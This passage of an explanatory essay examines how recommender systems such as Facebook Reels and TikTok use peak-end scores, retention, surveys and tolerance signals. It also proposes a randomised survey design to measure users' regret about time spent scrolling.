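The peak-end score favors B regardless of what her free time is worth, so a system trained on it would learn nothing about her alternatives. The score agrees with the fuller calculation only when her free time is worth more than the break-even value of about 3.3.

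Such a system could also raise its score without increasing her enjoyment. If it showed her the nasty comment halfway through session A, and her feelings about each block stayed the same, the session would end on a +4. With +4 as the peak, the peak-end score would rise from 1 to 4, but her total enjoyment would still be 170.

### Facebook's experiment with peaks and endings

Meta has tried the peak-end rule on a very large scale to improve retention on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. *Not All Impressions Are Created Equal*, by Yuyan Wang of Stanford University and six colleagues at Meta, describes the attempt. The paper is listed in RecSys' *Accepted Contributions* (2025), the list of papers at a conference on recommender systems.

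Existing models of retention give every video the same weight. People watch short videos passively and in long runs, so it is hard to connect any one video with whether the viewer comes back. Clicks happen constantly and follow their cause within seconds, but a return comes later and has many possible causes, so even a huge amount of data may not reveal which videos mattered.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the peak and the end of each session, whether the user will return. Their method feeds this prediction into the ranking system alongside its other goals. They tried several psychological rules for choosing which moments to use, and the peak-end rule worked best.

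They ran a long-term A/B test that gave the new ranking to randomly chosen users while others kept the old one. The new ranking significantly increased the number of daily Reels users and the total number of sessions, and use of the wider Facebook app also rose. The researchers estimated the gain at about $555 million a year in revenue, based on the company's public figures, and described it as one of the largest they have seen on the platform.

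The experiment is good evidence that peaks and endings help a system bring people back, but weaker evidence that they do so through memory. The system presumably has to identify peaks from behaviour, because it can't survey people every five minutes about how they feel, and a burst of likes is not the same as a moment of intense pleasure. The end of a session may also predict return for reasons unrelated to memory. Someone who stops in the middle of a good video because her bus has arrived may come back sooner than someone who stops because she is bored, regardless of what either remembers. In the Bath experiments, the last post had no detectable effect on how people rated a session afterwards, which gives some reason to suspect that endings predict return through something other than memory.

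### Why coming back is not endorsement

Wang and colleagues take the increase in users and sessions to suggest "an improved long-term user experience". People tend to return to things they like, and there is direct evidence that memory guides the choice. Wirtz and colleagues (2003), cited by Kahneman and Riis, found that people's wish to repeat a holiday followed how much they remembered enjoying it. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) presents a mathematical model in which people choose between options by recalling only the peak and the end of past experiences. It notes that researchers have studied how this kind of recall affects later decisions less than they have studied the effect on memory itself.

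If people decide whether to return based on how they remember a session, a system that learns from return visits learns mainly about remembered utility and repeats its errors. Suppose a viewer watches an hour of videos and rates them 0, except for two very funny five-minute stretches, one in the middle and one at the end, which she rates +8. The hour holds 80 rating-minutes of enjoyment and has a peak-end score of 8. An hour of videos that she rates a steady +4 holds 240 rating-minutes but has a peak-end score of only 4. A system trained on peaks and endings would prefer the first hour, although it contains only a third of the enjoyment.

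The published results don't show that Reels became like this. The system also pursued other goals, and the videos between the peaks may have improved too. But we can't tell from the number of returning users whether the hours improved overall or only their highlights did, because either could produce the same number.

Holidays may also be a poor guide to phone use, because choosing a holiday takes thought and money, which gives people reason to consult their memories. The student can open Instagram forty times a day without recalling any earlier session, so she may return out of habit or because her friends are there. The American students who used platforms they wished did not exist would have counted as retained users.

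Return has one advantage over watch time. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's impulsive part decides how long a session lasts, but the forward-looking part decides whether to start one. If a change makes sessions longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish and less valuable. A company that measured use only among people who still opened the app would miss this, because those with the best alternatives leave first. By this reasoning, a rise in daily users is a better sign than a rise in session length.

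But the model assumes that people can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth. If they remember the funniest clip and forget the dull stretches, they will open the app too often. Links and embedded videos weaken the signal further, because they put content in front of people who never decided to visit. The return rate is therefore some evidence of value, but a system can raise it by improving only how people remember their visits.

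### Asking people whether they will return

Surveys seem to offer a way round these problems, but the question that a company chooses depends on what it wants to predict. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions on a large social media platform. All of the researchers work at Meta. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the platform showed users in 18 countries a short survey immediately after a recommended video. Different groups answered different questions:

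- How likely were they to come back to the platform for similar posts? (63,708 answers)
- How far did the video match their interests? (58,872 answers)
- Was the video worth their time? (76,263 answers)

The last question is closest to a wasted-time judgment, although it covers one video instead of an evening. The first, which the researchers call Retentive Relevance, asks people to predict their own behaviour. The student could truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing it were not true.

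Bakhshi and colleagues then tested how much each answer helped predict whether a person would come back the next day. A model that used people's recent activity, the type of video and other records was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding the answer about whether the video was worth their time left it at 78%, and the answer about interests hardly changed it.

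One explanation is that people answer "Was this video worth your time?" carelessly, so their answers contain little information. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain everything, because the answers correlated at 0.63 with those about returning when the researchers compared people's averages within the same type of content. The other explanation is that people can find a video worthwhile without feeling drawn back, or feel drawn back by videos they don't find worthwhile. In that case, a company that keeps only the questions that predict return will discard the one closest to the user's own judgment of whether her time was well spent.

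This judgment may still be related to return, since the result shows only that the answer adds nothing to a model that already has a month of the person's activity. A single video is also a small part of why anyone opens an app the next day.

Because few people answer surveys, the researchers trained another model to predict, for any user and video, how the user would answer the question about returning. The ranking system then promoted videos when the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and demoted them when it was below 38%. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large (0.026%). Complaints changed more, with reports of bad content falling by about 1.4% and use of the "not interested" button by 2.6%.

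The fall in complaints matters because it suggests better content without relying on whether users return. But the student had no complaint about her clips, so it tells us little about evenings like hers. In an October 2025 version of their paper, Bakhshi and colleagues criticized engagement signals for missing "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published abstract mentions only whether a recommendation supports future return, and the researchers now state that next-day predictions and a two-week test do not establish longer-run value to users.

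Other companies use surveys mainly to find content that people object to. According to the RecSys conference list, a team at TikTok trained a model on answers to survey questions in the feed. After the company added the model to the app, user reports fell by 2.5% and dislikes by 2.6%. Such a survey can detect offensive videos but will miss inoffensive ones that keep people up late.

### Videos that people merely put up with

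Behaviour can reveal some dissatisfaction without a survey. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies two states between interest and disinterest. In hesitation, a person is unsure whether she wants something and spends effort deciding. In tolerance, she starts on something that looks promising and continues for a while after realising she doesn't want it. Most systems record the click as a success in either case.

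The researchers first ran two surveys through a Chinese community for software developers, which produced 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said yes when asked whether they felt "frustrated, annoyed, or that your time has been wasted" after spending considerable time on something and finding it uninteresting. These figures probably overstate the problem. The second survey's question lists three complaints and no positive alternative, and a person who felt any one of them could say yes.

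Zou and colleagues then looked for the same state in behavioural records. They counted a viewing as tolerance if a user clicked on a video but watched a smaller share of it than usual for that user. In two rounds of A/B tests on a Chinese streaming service, with 80,000 users in each test group, they changed how the ranking system learned from such viewings. In one round, the system treated them as signs of disinterest. In the other, it treated them as weak signs of interest, giving less weight to those further below the user's average.

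Over seven days, next-day retention rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in another, while the time people spent watching fell. The researchers suggest that the new ranking removed viewing time that had added no value. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues supports that reading, since more moreish content should produce longer sessions and less frequent returns, and the tests found the opposite. But a week is too short to tell whether the improvement lasted, and neither figure measures what people thought of their time.

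In Zeelenberg and colleagues' terms, tolerance is closer to disappointment than to regret, because it picks up videos that turned out worse than they looked. The student watched her clips to the end because they were funny, so her evening would contain hardly any tolerance and look like three hours of strong interest. A system that learned to avoid tolerance might make her problem worse by replacing the few dull clips that gave her a chance to stop.

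The measure has other weaknesses. A short viewing can still be useful, as when someone closes a cooking video after ten seconds because she has already seen how much salt to add. The measure also compares each viewing with the person's own average, so some viewings will always fall below that average, however good the feed becomes.

### A design for learning from regret

None of these signals measures the student's verdict at eight in the morning. A company could ask for it directly, but it would have to deal with the biases in the answer. It could measure some of those biases by randomly changing things that should not affect the judgment.

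One version of such an experiment would use a pause in the feed after 20 minutes. Everyone in the experiment would see the same kinds of videos before the pause, including one flat one. The software would vary three things independently:

- **Ending:** the flat video comes either at the start or just before the pause.
- **Delay:** the question about those 20 minutes appears either during the pause or at nine the next morning.
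- **Wording:** people either rate their agreement with "That time was wasted" or answer a balanced question about whether the time was well spent or wasted.

Both questions would use a scale from 1 (well spent) to 7 (wasted), with the labels adapted to the wording. Because chance decides who gets which version, the difference between the average answers estimates the effect of each change. The simplest model is:

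answer = judgment + a × (flat ending) + b × (next morning) + c × (one-sided wording) + noise

Each bracket is 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a flat ending adds 0.3 points to answers given during the pause, and one-sided wording adds 0.5. If someone answers 5 under both conditions, her corrected answer is 5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 4.2. With 4,000 answers that typically vary by 1.6 points, the company could estimate the effect of the wording to within about 0.1 points. Meta collected many times that number of answers for each of its three questions.

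The company should also estimate the effect of the ending separately for each delay, since a dull last video may matter less by morning. If the video felt worse in one position than in the other, part of the effect could be legitimate, because the position would have changed the experience as well as the memory. Momentary ratings from a separate group would help check this.

Biases that are the same for all content hardly matter to a recommender system. If one-sided wording adds 0.5 points to every answer, the order of the videos stays the same. Biases that differ between kinds of content do more damage because they can change that order. Suppose people rate how wasted their time was, with higher numbers meaning more wasted. With one-sided wording, they give comedy clips 4.0 and documentaries 3.5, but with balanced wording they give them 3.2 and 3.4. A system trained on the one-sided answers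 would replace comedy with documentaries, while one trained on the balanced answers would slightly favor comedy. The wording effect therefore has to be estimated for each kind of content, which takes far more answers than estimating a single average.

This step matters even more when a company trains a model to predict the answers of people it never surveyed. If respondents call comedy a waste of time because documentaries sound more respectable, the model will reproduce that bias in its predictions for millions of users, including those who don't share it.

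People who ignore the survey can also bias its results. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, length of membership and activity to give more weight to the kinds of users who rarely answered. They also varied the order of the possible responses and placed surveys after videos that people had skipped as well as ones they had watched. A study of regret would need the same precautions, but weighting can't correct for differences the company doesn't know about. If people who worry about screen time are more likely to answer a question about it, they may still be overrepresented after the responses are weighted by age and activity.

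### Delay is partly information

Correcting for delay in the same way as for wording would be a mistake. If regret rises by 0.6 points overnight, part of the increase may come from fading memory and a general belief that scrolling is wasteful, but part may come from tiredness and an unwritten essay, which the student is right to consider. Subtracting the whole 0.6 would remove the information about these consequences, which is the main thing the morning's answer can add.

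A second random assignment could help show whether regret changes overnight because people had overlooked costs or because of fading memory or general beliefs. Before answering during the pause, a random half of the people would note when they had to get up and what else they had meant to do that evening. If this reminder raised their regret by 0.4 points, most of the overnight change would probably reflect overlooked costs. If it made no difference, fading memory or general beliefs would become more likely explanations, although people would still notice some costs, such as how tired they feel, only in the morning.

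### What no correction can supply

Randomising the wording shows how much it changes people's answers, but not which wording is right. A balanced question is a sensible standard, but it must still suggest some way of thinking about the evening. The experiment also can't undo a belief that had already made the videos less enjoyable, because people hold that belief whatever the last clip is and whenever they are asked.

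Even a perfectly corrected answer would be hard to turn into recommendations, because people often regret the session rather than any particular video in it. If a system attributed the student's regret to each clip, it would learn to avoid whatever she had been watching at midnight, including the funniest clips, which might be an excellent use of ten minutes on a train. Her regret is better evidence of when the feed should offer her a chance to stop.

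Kleinberg and colleagues similarly propose that, instead of maximising survey answers, a platform could use a fairly small number of them to find out whether longer sessions are good for its users. If people's ratings rise with session length at first and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Breaks offer a further test, because someone who is still enjoying the feed will carry on after a break, while someone who has had enough may leave. In Bao's simulations, breaks and default limits also made viewers better off in the long run.

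Minimising regret would be a poor goal in any case, because a person who never opens the app never regrets using it. In the earlier example where catchier videos were also better, the user gained most when she viewed about two more items per session than she wanted. Removing everything catchy would have eliminated those unwanted items but reduced the value she got by almost a fifth.

The design also doesn't settle which standard a company should use. It can give the company a less distorted record of the student's regret, but that is not the same as what she would endorse with full information. Nor does it determine how much her enjoyment at eleven should count against her verdict at eight. Someone at the company has to choose that weighting in the ranking formula, and a formula that leaves out regret gives her verdict at eight no weight.
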